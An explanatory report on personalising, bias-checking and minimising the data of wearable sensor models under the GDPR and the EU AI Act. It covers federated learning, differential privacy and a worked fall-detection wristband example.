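Recent experiments suggest that seconds or minutes can make a large difference. Burzer, Beigl and Riedel (2026), in *BayaHAR*, start with a model that turns each three-second window into a list of numbers. For every activity, the device stores the average of these lists over the training data, which they call a prototype, and it assigns a new window to the activity with the nearest prototype. During calibration, the method moves each prototype towards the user's own average. The weight it gives to the user's average is

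(*N*/*u*) / (1/*p* + *N*/*u*)

where *N* is the number of the user's windows for that activity, *u* is how much those windows vary and *p* is how much the training windows vary. With a single window, the method sets *u* equal to *p*, so the user's data gets a weight of one half. With 16 windows that vary as much as the training data, the weight is 94%. The device needs no training recordings for this step, only the stored averages.

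Burzer and colleagues tested the method on people whose data had not trained the base model, using four datasets with 6 to 18 activities. Three seconds of data per activity (less than a minute in total) raised the F1 score by 2.76 to 33.44 points, depending on the dataset. With 48 seconds per activity (about 5 to 14 minutes in total), the gain was 6.8 to 33.7 points. Using sixteen times as much data more than doubled the smallest gain but hardly changed the largest.

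The calibration windows came from the same recordings as the test windows, chosen at random and without overlap, so calibration may help less when someone wears the band differently on a later day.

Other studies measured different tasks and counted calibration data in different ways:

| Study | Task | Data from the user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REFIT* (2026) | Correcting for a sensor put back on at a different angle | 1 to 5 minutes, unlabelled | Accuracy within 1.8 points of using the whole recording |
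| *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding* (2026) | Decoding speech from muscle signals | 3 minutes | No significant difference from full calibration |
| *Oto-Meal* (2026) | Detecting meals with an ear-worn sensor | 10% of the user's labelled data | 75.26% of events correct |
| *Oto-Meal* | The same | 20% | 80.38% correct |

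In the speech experiment, with 27 people, one minute of calibration brought most of the improvement but was still significantly worse than full calibration. Three minutes did not differ significantly from full calibration, but that does not prove it is just as good, particularly with so few people. In the meal experiment, doubling the share again to 40% added nearly three more points. The researchers did not measure how long calibration took or how much effort it required from the user, so a company cannot convert their percentages into minutes.

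The variety of activities in a recording may matter more than its length. The *REFIT* method worked with windows drawn at random from a whole recording, which covered several activities. In one dataset, about 21 continuous minutes of data gave an accuracy of 0.501, compared with 0.851 for the same number of windows drawn at random. A guided routine with a few seconds each of standing, walking and climbing stairs could therefore work better than a band that records in the background for an hour, and it would reveal much less about the user's day.

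### When the average hides a group

A model can have an average accuracy of 90% while being right 95% of the time for nine users in ten and only 45% of the time for the tenth. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* recommends reporting results for each person, because monitoring may matter most to the safety of the workers it serves worst. Splitting the data at random also hides this variation. In Pebrianto's KU-HAR test, the standard deviation between test groups was 0.107 when each group contained different people, but only 0.031 when the windows were split at random.

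Differences between people become a bias problem when they are linked to characteristics such as age, disability or skin tone. There are physical reasons to check for all three. Melanin absorbs part of a pulse sensor's light, especially at the green wavelengths that many wristbands use, so darker skin tends to return a weaker signal. A brighter light or another wavelength may compensate. Someone who pushes a walking frame keeps both wrists fairly still, so a wrist sensor may miss their steps. Yamane and colleagues warned that older people's walking and running can look alike. These examples don't show how much accuracy a particular product loses, so its maker has to measure that.

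A useful check needs enough people in each group, and more hours of data from each person cannot make up for having too few people. Suppose a band meets its target for every one of *n* randomly chosen people in a group. The share of the whole group for whom it fails could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. That limit is 26% for ten people and 10% for 30. The company needs 59 people to bring it below 5%.

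This is a good reason to recruit people from small groups directly. If 5% of future users have a certain disability, a random panel would need about 1,180 volunteers to include 59 of them. A company that recruits 59 people with the disability, plus a smaller general panel, can run the same check with far fewer recordings. If the check reveals a problem, the company can record more people from that group, offer calibration or change the sensor.

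To compare groups, the company has to know which group each person belongs to. Age and gender are not special category data, as van Bekkum (2024) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, but disability and ethnic origin are. Skin tone alone is less clear. The CJEU has held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin, but a record of skin tone may reveal it, so a careful company would treat skin tone as special category data. Volunteers can give explicit consent to this use of their data, but consent is harder to obtain for archived customer data.

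### What Article 4a allows

Another route is Article 4a of the AI Act, which allows the providers of an AI system and the organisations that use it (deployers) to process special category data without explicit consent in order to detect and correct bias. The GDPR permits EU laws to make exceptions like this for reasons of substantial public interest, and the European Parliament and Council describe bias detection and correction as such a reason.

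Article 4a keeps the conditions of the old Article 10(5), which never started to apply, and extends them to many more organisations.

| | Old Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Providers of high-risk systems | Also deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models |
| When it applies | From August 2026, as first planned | Already |
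| Test | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Safeguards | Six conditions | The same six conditions |

van Bekkum, writing about the old rule, described a Dutch dating app that a national human rights body had told to correct its algorithm. The app was not a high-risk system, so its developer could not use the exception. Under Article 4a it could, and so could the maker of an ordinary fitness tracker, or a care home that suspects its fall detectors of missing falls among residents with darker skin. The possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. For these additional users, the article permits bias checks but does not require them, as the law firm Orrick also notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

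Providers of high-risk systems can already rely on Article 4a, and so look for bias before Article 10 requires them to.

The exception does not cover ordinary training. If the maker of a pulse-based mood watch wants more recordings to raise the watch's average accuracy, it still needs explicit consent for any health data. New recordings from a group for whom the watch works poorly are a harder case, since adding them to the training set might count as correcting a bias. But the maker would have to delete the special category data once it had corrected the bias, and could not use that data to retrain later versions. Consent is therefore the more practical basis for recordings that a company wants to keep.

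### When sensitive data is "strictly necessary"

van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" through the CJEU's earlier case law. In *Schecke* (2010), the court rejected a measure because others would have intruded less and "still contribute effectively" to the aim. In the train ticket case, the court asked whether an alternative worked "as effectively". On the *Schecke* wording, an alternative might rule out the use of sensitive data even if it works slightly less well. The court also expects a measure to be precisely defined, so "checking for bias" is too vague a purpose.

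The maker of a pulse sensor could ask whether heart-rate errors are larger on darker skin. It could first compare the errors with the strength of the returning light, which the band already measures. If that does not answer the question, it might ask a few hundred of its 100,000 customers about their skin tone at the wrist rather than their ethnic origin. Skin tone affects the sensor, and a question about ancestry would be more intrusive and less informative.

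The maker must also meet all six conditions:

| Condition in Article 4a | For the skin-tone check |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Explain why the light readings were not enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Store skin tone under codes, separate from customer accounts, and block other uses |
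| Strict, documented access for authorised people bound to confidentiality | Name the analysts and log each access |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Run the check within the company |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a date in advance, and delete sooner if the corrected model passes |
| Written reasons in the company's GDPR records | State why the check needed skin tone and why other data failed |

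Synthetic data is a weaker alternative to real sensitive data than the first condition suggests. Van Bekkum explains that developers need a representative sample of real sensitive data to generate realistic synthetic data, so they may need the exception anyway.

The rest of the GDPR still applies, including data minimisation and the need for a lawful basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. The maker of a fitness tracker cannot use this basis because it has no such duty, and the basis is doubtful for any provider before Article 10 applies. These companies would probably have to rely on legitimate interest. Customers could then object, and if many did, the remaining sample might no longer represent the users.

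### Where would the labels come from?

Article 4a permits companies to use sensitive data, but they may not have it. A wristband maker, for example, knows its customers' heart rates but usually has no record of their skin tone or disabilities. Van Bekkum mentions that companies could ask people directly, run data donation campaigns or infer the characteristic from other data. Each method has drawbacks for sensor data. People who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who ignore it, and customers who distrust the company have good reason to ignore it. Inferring disability from gait would create health records about people who never disclosed a disability, and errors in the inference could hide the bias the company is trying to detect.

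Groups are also hard to define. Researchers have long debated whether people should state their own ethnic origin or have someone else assign it by fixed criteria, and the categories differ between countries. Skin tone is easier to measure. Disability is a difficult category because a condition such as arthritis can affect one person's walk severely and another's hardly at all. A company might learn more if it grouped people by what affects the signal, such as whether they use a walking frame.

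Another objection is that the law does not define bias or specify how large a difference between groups is too large. The European Commission has requested a technical standard that covers procedures for detecting and addressing bias. Van Bekkum expects that, without more guidance, smaller providers in particular will lack the knowledge to remove discriminatory effects.

One of van Bekkum's main criticisms of the old rule was that only providers could use it, although they often do not know how customers use their systems. Article 4a resolves this, so a care home can now check its own fall detectors for bias. It still cannot send residents' sensitive data to the manufacturer, because no other party may have access. It could presumably report that the detectors miss more falls in one group, but the manufacturer would then have to reproduce the problem with its own volunteers.

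The deletion rule makes bias checks harder to repeat. A model update can reintroduce a bias that the company has already corrected, but by then the company should have deleted the labels it used to find that bias. It can keep the test results, but it would have to collect the labels again to test the new version on each group.

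## Where the data is processed and how long it is kept

Article 4a sets a deletion date for the sensitive labels used in a bias check. The company has to decide for itself where to process all other sensor data and when to delete it. A wristband's signal could stay on the band, go to the wearer's phone or be stored on a company server for years, and the choice affects who can see it.

### Six points where someone could see the data

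*SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), describes how personal data moves through a pipeline with three parties. Clients supply the data, a collector gathers it, and a server trains the model and later runs it. For the wristband, these parties might be the wearer, the maker and a cloud company that the maker hires. Under the GDPR, the maker would usually be the controller and the cloud company its processor.

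Data travels this route once to train the model and again whenever a customer uses the model. Afterwards, the data can remain in the collector's archive and in the trained model.

| Point in the pipeline | What someone could see there | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data as it arrives | Volunteers' raw signals | Computing features on the band, federated learning |
| Training data after preparation | Windows and labels sent to the cloud company | Dropping channels, coarsening values |
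| Customers' data as it arrives | Live signals | Running the model on the band |
| Customers' data after preparation | Features sent to the cloud company | Using fewer features |
| Archive | Whatever the maker has kept | Deletion |
| Trained model | Traces of the training data | Differential privacy |

A measure taken on the band usually protects the data at later points too, because the maker cannot lose data it never received. If a measure is applied only to the finished model, the data is unprotected at the earlier points, so the wearer has to trust both the maker and the cloud company.

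### Computing features on the band

The simplest measure is to compute the features on the band and send only those. In the running example, sending ten numbers per window instead of the raw readings cuts the number of values sent by 99.4%. This doesn't reduce accuracy if the model uses only those ten features. If the band also runs the model, it may only need to send an alarm.

The features can still reveal a lot. In the experiment by Shaowang and colleagues, ten features were enough to identify the right person among four about 69% of the time. The maker could not compute other features later without the raw signals, so it might record raw signals from volunteers during development and settle the list of features before customers' bands start sending them.

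### Training on the devices

Federated learning moves the training itself to the devices:

1. The company's server sends the current model to many bands or phones.
2. Each device trains the model on its own recordings.
3. Each device returns its changed parameters (the numbers that define the model) but no readings.
4. The server averages the parameters into a new shared model and starts another round.

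Devices with more data usually count for more in the average:

new model = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ stands for the parameters from device *k*, *n*ₖ for its number of training examples and *n* for the total across all devices.

Two recent experiments compared federated learning with ordinary training on one server. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) used acceleration data from 15 people doing eight activities. *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* includes this comparison for earbuds and smart glasses.

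| Experiment | People | Split by person? | Central training | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peretti and colleagues | 15 | No | 89% | 81% |
| Earbuds | 30 | Yes | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| Smart glasses | 24 | Yes | 84.9% | 85.2% |

The small differences for earbuds and glasses are well within the variation between test groups, and those tests used people the model had never seen. The eight-point loss comes from a test in which every person's data appeared in both training and testing, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform for new users. Peretti and colleagues also used the test windows to decide when to stop training the central model, which may have slightly improved its result. On this evidence, federated learning can leave performance unchanged or reduce it noticeably, so a developer has to measure the loss for the product in question. All three comparisons were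 simulations on data that researchers had already collected.

Sharing a model helped in Peretti and colleagues' experiments. Models trained separately for each person were only 30% to 60% accurate when tested on everyone. When the researchers removed one activity from each person's data, the shared federated model recognised the missing combinations of person and activity better than the centrally trained one.

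That is encouraging for fall detection, since most bands will never record a fall. But each activity was missing for only one or two of the 15 people, whereas falls would be missing for almost everyone. Another obstacle is that users rarely have clean labels for their own recordings.

### What the updates give away

Even if the readings stay on the device, a server can reconstruct them from the model updates it receives. It invents a recording, calculates the update that recording would have produced, and adjusts the recording until the calculated update matches the real one. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works on household energy data. The method could reconstruct both a home's past consumption and the later values that the model was learning to predict.

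Their attacker follows the rules of the system but inspects what it receives. It knows the model and the training settings and has similar data from elsewhere. A device maker would probably have all three. Each household also sent its update after a single training step on one batch of data. A band that trains for longer before sending an update would presumably be harder to attack, but *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that such attacks now extend to large batches and can exploit leakage that builds up over many rounds.

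Developers therefore often combine federated learning with encryption that shows the server only the combined update from many devices. They can also train entirely on encrypted data, but Staab and colleagues report that this still works only for simple models, and it does not protect the finished model. Someone who can query or copy that model may still learn about the people whose data trained it.

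### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, *X* and *X*′, that differ in a single record. A training method *A* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *O*,

Pr[*A*(*X*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*X*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Ignoring δ, which allows for a small chance of failure, one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and 148 times as likely if ε is 5.

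To achieve this, developers usually modify each training step. They calculate how each example would change the model, cap the size of that change, add up the capped changes and add random noise. The noise hides the contribution of individual examples but makes the model less accurate. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment on video in which accuracy fell from 76% at an ε of 5 to 45% at an ε of 1. Results may differ for motion sensors.

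Noise especially harms the detection of falls because they are rare in the training data. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (Sana, 2026) varied the amount of noise according to how many falls each batch contained. Compared with uniform noise, this improved the F-score by 3.3%, 8.5% and 7.5% on three public datasets. These figures do not show how much accuracy is lost compared with using no noise. The test also split overlapping windows at random rather than by person, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for new users.

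The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. In Sana's definition, a record is one sample, so the guarantee covers a single ten-second window. A volunteer who wears the band for 100 hours supplies 36,000 windows, and the guarantee weakens with each one until it gives the volunteer as a whole practically no protection. To protect people, a company should count all of one person's data as one record, which requires more noise. A regulator who sees only a value for ε cannot tell which definition the company used.

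The band could instead add noise to the readings before sending them, which would also protect them from the maker, but this tends to reduce accuracy much more. *C-AAE* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind that made people harder to re-identify but did not recognise activities accurately enough for practical use.

Differential privacy can also work against data minimisation. Staab and colleagues point out that a model trained with noise needs more data to reach the same accuracy. A developer who could meet a target with 50 volunteers may have to recruit many more, and the noise does not hide their recordings from the developer. Differential privacy makes more sense for a model that the company installs on millions of phones, where anyone might extract it, than for one that stays on a well-guarded server. Removing irrelevant features reduces the damage from noise, so the channel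 tests described earlier are worth doing first.

### Synthetic recordings

A company can also train a generator on real recordings and use it to produce synthetic ones. If the maker hires an outside developer, it could give the developer synthetic recordings of falls instead of the volunteers' data.

The maker still has to collect real recordings to train the generator. The generator may also memorise some of them and reproduce them almost unchanged. Staab and colleagues warn that this is more likely when the original dataset is small. Recordings of real falls are scarce, so the ones a maker would most like to replace with synthetic data are also the most likely to be memorised. Training the generator with differential privacy provides a formal privacy guarantee, but again somewhat reduces the quality of the synthetic data.

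### Is it minimisation if the band records just as much?

None of these techniques makes the sensor record less.

| Technique | What it removes | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Features computed on the band | Raw signals from the upload | The features and what they reveal |
| Federated learning | Readings from the maker's server | The updates and the finished model |
| Differential privacy in training | Most traces of one record in the model | Everything the maker collected |
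| Synthetic data | Real recordings from the set that others receive | The originals, and any that the generator memorised |

Recital 69 of the AI Act is the most obvious argument for counting federated learning as data minimisation, because it lists bringing the algorithm to the data as one way to comply with principles that include minimisation. Similarly, Article 25(2) of the GDPR covers who can access the data as well as how much there is. Staab and colleagues define minimisation more broadly, as any change to the data that reduces the information available at one of the six points.

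The CJEU's necessity test supports the same conclusion. A central archive duplicates readings already stored on the devices. If federated learning works as well as central training, as it did with the earbuds and glasses, the maker can hardly argue that the duplicate is necessary.

The opposing argument starts from Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, which limits the personal data itself and not just who can access it. Confidentiality is a separate principle, in Article 5(1)(f). Recital 69 of the AI Act also lists encryption, which does not reduce the amount of data, so being on the list does not show that a technique reduces data. The recital's "those principles" include data protection by design, and federated learning may be listed as a way to comply with that principle.

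The maker is also not exempt from the GDPR just because it never receives the readings. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, the CJEU held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. A maker that decides every band will train on its wearer's pulse is in a similar position. It would probably also need consent under the ePrivacy Directive, because it would be retrieving information from customers' devices.

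Federated learning can increase the amount of data used. The panel of 300 volunteers described earlier supplies 3,000 hours of recordings, all of which the company can look at. If the bands of 100,000 customers each trained on ten hours, the total would be a million hours. The customers would keep their recordings, but the training would use data from over 300 times as many people.

The opposing argument is correct about what the band records. Federated learning is a good way to avoid the maker needing its own copy of the data, but it does not show that the model needs the pulse channel, a sampling rate of 64 Hz or data from every customer. The maker has to justify those choices as it would for a central dataset. Some of them may be harder to justify, because the maker cannot check recordings on other people's devices for errors and gaps.

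### Giving an AI agent an answer instead of the record

Once a product is in use, the amount of data it needs can fall much further. Some people now ask AI agents about their sleep or heart rate, and the agent often receives the whole record to answer one question. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and the record. A language model translates the question into a fixed type of query without seeing the record. Ordinary code then checks what the user has permitted and calculates the answer.

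The program releases the least detailed of four levels that answers the question:

- whether a threshold was met
- a comparison with the user's normal range
- the values
- the raw samples

Someone who asks how often they slept less than six hours gets a count of nights, and the agent never sees how long they slept each night.

Kodathala and colleagues tested nine models on 100 questions about ten invented people, each with 45 days of data. They compared the program with giving the agent the whole record and with giving it tools to fetch any data.

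| | Whole record | Unrestricted tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Privacy tests with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% |

The agent saw 12.5 times as much data per question when it had the whole record. The accuracy gain falls from 14 points to about 7 without the runs that hit a length limit and one question that suited the program's own rule. The leak rate is low largely by design, because the agent never received the figures that the tests checked for. On an outside set of questions, the program was better at refusing those it could not answer (84% against 48%) but slightly worse at answering the rest (50% against 56%).

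For a company that offers such an agent, the experiment weakens the claim that the agent needs the full record to answer well. The experiment did not cover training, so it does not show that anyone could train a fall detector on counts and ranges. The full record also still exists in the user's store, and an agent could reconstruct much of it by asking enough questions. The program can cap the number of answers per day, but the study did not test the cap.

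### When the raw signals can go

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of the processing requires. Storage costs will not force the company to delete the data. At two bytes per reading, the 2.88 billion readings from the 50 volunteers in the running example take up less than 6 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card.

The Working Party advises companies to delete raw data after extracting what they need. This works well for a finished product that sends ten features per window, but deleting at that point is usually too early during development. The company can delete the raw signals once it has finalised the features, checked the labels and confirmed that the model meets its target on new people. After that, it needs a specific reason to keep them.

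| Reason to keep raw signals | What may be enough |
|---|---|
| Retraining | New recordings, plus a sample of the old ones |
| Comparing a new version with the old one | The test recordings only |
| Tracing an error | A short clip around the event |
| Audits | Documentation, test results and the test recordings |

Retraining is the most common reason for keeping old recordings. The EDPS describes data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually changes and its predictions get worse. For example, wearers may grow older, or a new strap may let the band sit more loosely. The EDPS suggests retraining regularly, either on a schedule or when monitoring detects a change. However, it describes retraining with new data, and drift makes old recordings less useful. Drift is therefore a better reason to collect a little data regularly than to keep all of it indefinitely. Old recordings of rare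 events are an exception, because a fall from three years ago may still be one of the few the company has recorded.

To help the developer investigate missed falls, the band could store only the last few minutes of raw signal, continuously overwriting older data. If the wearer reports a missed fall before the recording is overwritten, the app can send it to the developer with the wearer's permission. Someone who has just fallen may not report it until the next day, so the company has to account for that delay when choosing how long the band keeps the signal.

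Audits justify keeping less data than companies may assume. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this documentation describes the data and does not include the recordings. Article 74(12) gives authorities access to the training, validation and test data where they need it, but sets no retention period for that data. Keeping everything for ten years in case an authority asks would be hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling against Digi, which had kept a copy of its customer data after the tests were over.

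Keeping only the test recordings is a reasonable compromise. If ten of the 50 volunteers formed the test group, the company could delete four fifths of the raw signals and still test every new version of the model on the same people. The company could not retrain the model from scratch, however. The test would also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers tend to tune a model to a test they know well.

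### When the model is personal data too

Deleting the recordings does not help much if the model has memorised them. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, considering the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

Whether a trained sensor model is personal data depends partly on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new window with stored examples, contains pieces of the training data. A model calibrated to one wearer describes how that person moves, so it is personal data as long as the company or the device links it to them. A small decision tree trained on averages from hundreds of people may well be anonymous. Large neural networks are harder to classify and need testing.

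One common test is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from the model's output whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The EDPS explains that models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. A developer who has split the data by person can easily check for this by comparing the model's confidence on training and test volunteers. If an attacker could separate the two groups much better than by guessing, the model leaks information about its training data. Failure to separate them is weaker evidence that the model doesn't leak, since someone may find a better attack.

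Collecting less data can make this problem worse. With the same amount of training, a model processes each recording in a small dataset more often, and Staab and colleagues note that repetition increases memorisation. A developer who cuts a study from 200 people to 50 spares 150 people but may expose the other 50 more. Training for less time or adding some noise can offset this, so the developer should repeat the membership test after reducing the dataset.

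If the model contains personal data, the company needs a legal basis and a retention period for the model as well as for the recordings. It also has to decide what to do when a volunteer withdraws consent. Retraining without that person's data is the most thorough option, but the company can only do it if it has kept the other volunteers' recordings.

### A closed loop for drowsy drivers

EU law gives companies much less discretion over data from driver-monitoring systems. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 on vehicle safety requires cars to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted. Under Article 6(3), these systems may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need for their purpose "within the closed-loop system". Third parties may never have access to the data, and the system must delete it immediately after processing.

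This settles where the data stays, who may see it and how long it lasts, and detailed rules also limit what the systems can do with it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires drowsiness warnings to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. These warnings rely mainly on how the driver steers and keeps to the lane. Distraction warnings can use a camera. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reports that all newly built cars and vans have needed a camera-based system since 7 July 2026. According to an annex published by the Council of the EU, the system may use the images but may not identify the driver.

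The right retention period depends on the purpose, even within one car, because a drowsiness warning is useless a minute later but a crash record is needed after the collision. Article 6 also requires an event data recorder to store speed, braking and other data from just before, during and after a collision. The driver cannot switch it off, and authorities can use the data for accident research. The recorder must anonymise its data and may not store anything that identifies the car or its owner.

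The closed loop also affects training, which the regulation does not mention. A carmaker cannot collect data on drowsy drivers from the cars it has sold. Federated learning would also be hard to reconcile with the closed loop, because the car would have to keep the data until training, and the model update would then carry information out of the loop.

The carmaker therefore has to find its data elsewhere. The European Commission requires it to validate a drowsiness system with data from at least ten people who did not help to develop the system. They may drive in a simulator, or on a road with a safety backup. The system has to warn them by the time they are sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. A system that worked for all ten could still fail for up to a quarter of drivers, by the calculation given earlier for bias checks.

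Because of the closed loop, the carmaker learns little from the system's mistakes on the road. If the system misses a driver who is falling asleep, it has already deleted the data that might explain why. To improve the system, the carmaker has to recruit more participants. The vehicle rule does not limit the number of participants or set a sampling rate or deletion date for their recordings, but the GDPR still applies to those choices.

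## A worked example: justifying the dataset for a fall-detection wristband

EU law fixes where a car's driver-monitoring data stays and when the car deletes it, but the maker of a fall-detection wristband has to work out where to keep its data and when to delete it. The company in this example is imaginary, as is every figure not taken or calculated from a named source. It sells to people over 70, and its wristband is a medical device that counts as high-risk. The company writes a short entry in its file for each decision.

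### The purpose and the target

The company first considers "supporting the health and safety of older people" as its purpose, but that could justify recording almost anything. It writes instead:

> The wristband detects falls in people over 70 who live at home, so that someone they have chosen can help within minutes.

The company's marketing has to keep to the stated purpose too. The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, defines a system's intended purpose to include what the provider states in sales material, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. If the company advertised heart monitoring, its dataset would no longer match the product's intended purpose.

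A missed fall can be serious. About half of older people who fall cannot get up without help, even if uninjured, according to *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*. But a detector that misses fewer falls usually raises more false alarms. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) ran several detection methods on continuous recordings of real falls from a sensor on the lower back. The best method caught 75% of the falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, or 59 a week for someone who wears the sensor day and night. At a more sensitive setting, it caught 94% but raised 573 false alarms a week.

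An older person falls roughly once in 1,000 days. Over that time, the more sensitive setting would raise about 73,000 extra false alarms and improve the chance of detecting the fall by 19 percentage points. The real number of extra false alarms is probably lower, because each recording covers only 20 minutes around a fall and leaves out most of the time people spend asleep or in a chair.

Laboratory results can hide this problem. *MicroNAS* (2025) describes a detector for people with a lower-limb amputation that would catch 97 of 100 falls but raise an estimated 936 false alarms a day. The company therefore sets a limit for both kinds of error before its pilot, after consulting doctors and older people:

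The band must detect at least 80% of real falls, shown with 95% confidence, and raise no more than seven false alarms a week. The wearer has 30 seconds to cancel an alarm. We rejected a 95% detection target because it would cause so many false alarms that people would stop wearing the band. A help button covers some of the falls the band misses.

### Channels and sampling rate

In the pilot, 20 people over 70 wear a band for a week. It records acceleration at 100 Hz, air pressure and pulse. Younger volunteers wearing the same band stage 200 falls onto mats. The company trains each model on data from 16 of the older people and tests it for false alarms on data from the other four, rotating the groups until each person's data has been used for testing. It also splits the staged falls by person. It uses recordings from different days to measure how identifiable the 20 older people are.

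| Channels | Staged falls detected | False alarms per week | Wearer recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 190 of 200 | 27 | 40% |
| Acceleration and air pressure | 190 | 14 | 41% |
| Acceleration and pulse | 191 | 26 | 65% |
| All three | 191 | 14 | 66% |

*Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* lists air pressure among the usual signals for wearable fall detectors. In the pilot, adding air pressure halved the false alarms and hardly affected how easily wearers could be identified. Adding the pulse channel caught one more staged fall but made wearers much easier to identify. The pulse channel may still be useful, since a real fall may affect the pulse more than a planned drop onto a mat, but the company has no good evidence to justify recording everyone's pulse.

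> We record acceleration and air pressure. We rejected pulse because adding it detected only one more of 200 staged falls but raised recognition of the wearer from 41% to 66%. We rejected location because it does not help detect falls. The phone sends one position when the band raises an alarm.

The company then reduces the sampling rate of the acceleration recordings. The model detects 190 staged falls at both 100 and 50 Hz, 188 at 25 Hz and 171 at 12.5 Hz. The lowest defensible rate seems to be 25 Hz, but real falls may be gentler than staged ones, and detecting them may depend more on details in the signal.

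> We record at 50 Hz because the model detected no more falls at 100 Hz. When we have 20 real falls, we will repeat the test at 25 Hz. If the model detects as many falls as at 50 Hz, we will set some bands to 25 Hz to confirm the result, then lower the rate for the product.

### How much everyday life to record

The model also has to learn which movements are not falls. When the company trains it on week-long recordings from 4, 8 and 16 people, the number of false alarms drops from 28 to 20 to 14 a week. These results fit a power law:

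false alarms per week = 56 / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of people. The curve reaches the limit of seven false alarms a week at 64 people, who would supply 10,752 hours of recordings. With only two days of recordings from each of the 16 people, the model raises 15 false alarms a week instead of 14. If the curve keeps its shape, the company would then need 74 people but only 3,552 hours. It chooses the shorter recordings, which involve ten more people but only about a third as many hours.

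Predicting the result for 74 people from a pilot with 16 is risky, particularly as early curves tend to be too steep. The company therefore sets a stopping rule and a maximum:

> We record two days of everyday life per person, in batches of 20 people. We stop when the model raises no more than seven false alarms a week on people it was not trained on. We expect to reach this point with 80 people. If 100 are not enough, we will change the sensor or the model instead of recruiting more. We rejected one-week recordings because they reduced false alarms by only one a week.

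### Why staged falls are not enough

The company can learn little about real falls from the pilot. Twenty people wearing a band for a week produce 140 days of data, so the chance of recording even one fall is about 13%.

Staged falls are quick to collect, and developers have traditionally tested their detectors on young adults falling onto padded mattresses. A review by Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, found that systems developed this way perform poorly on real-world data. To measure the drop in performance, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, trained six kinds of model on 465 staged falls by 14 people, then tested them on other staged falls and on real ones, mostly by older people.

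| Model | F1 on staged falls | F1 on real falls | Real falls detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 37% |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 36% |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 48% |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 24% |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 67% |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 67% |

Four of the six missed more than half of the real falls. One possible reason comes from tests of FallLM, a simple model whose workings people can inspect. When Aderinola and colleagues trained it on staged falls, the patterns it most strongly associated with falling all included a hard impact, but when they trained it on real falls, some of the strongest patterns included only a medium impact. Part of the gap may also be because the staged and real falls were recorded with different sensors, worn in slightly different places.

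FallLM's score dropped the least because it sorts impacts into fixed levels of acceleration, which mean the same in every dataset. A company could use such a model to reduce its need for real falls somewhat, but even with real falls to learn from, FallLM scored 0.64, compared with 0.83 for Mantis.

We use staged falls to choose channels and find faults, but not as evidence that the band meets its target, because models trained on them have missed many real falls.

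### Waiting for real falls

Aderinola and colleagues cite an estimate that recording 100 real falls takes about 100,000 days of monitoring, or one fall per person every 2.7 years. The rate agrees well with *An Energy Efficient Wearable for Monitoring Elderly People Health* (2026), which reports that 32–42% of people over 70 fall each year.

The company can compare methods without the wait by using FARSEEING, the source of the real falls in these experiments. It contains 208 medically verified falls by 92 people. But the company still needs falls recorded at the wrist to train and test its product, because the recordings in these experiments came from the lower back, and a wrist moves differently when someone reaches out to break a fall.

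The company settles on 40 falls for training. In the experiments, most of the models came close to their best results with 25–50% of the 112 available training falls, or 28 to 56. A learning curve from the company's own study would not give a more exact answer, because with 30 falls, detecting one more or one fewer changes the result by over three percentage points.

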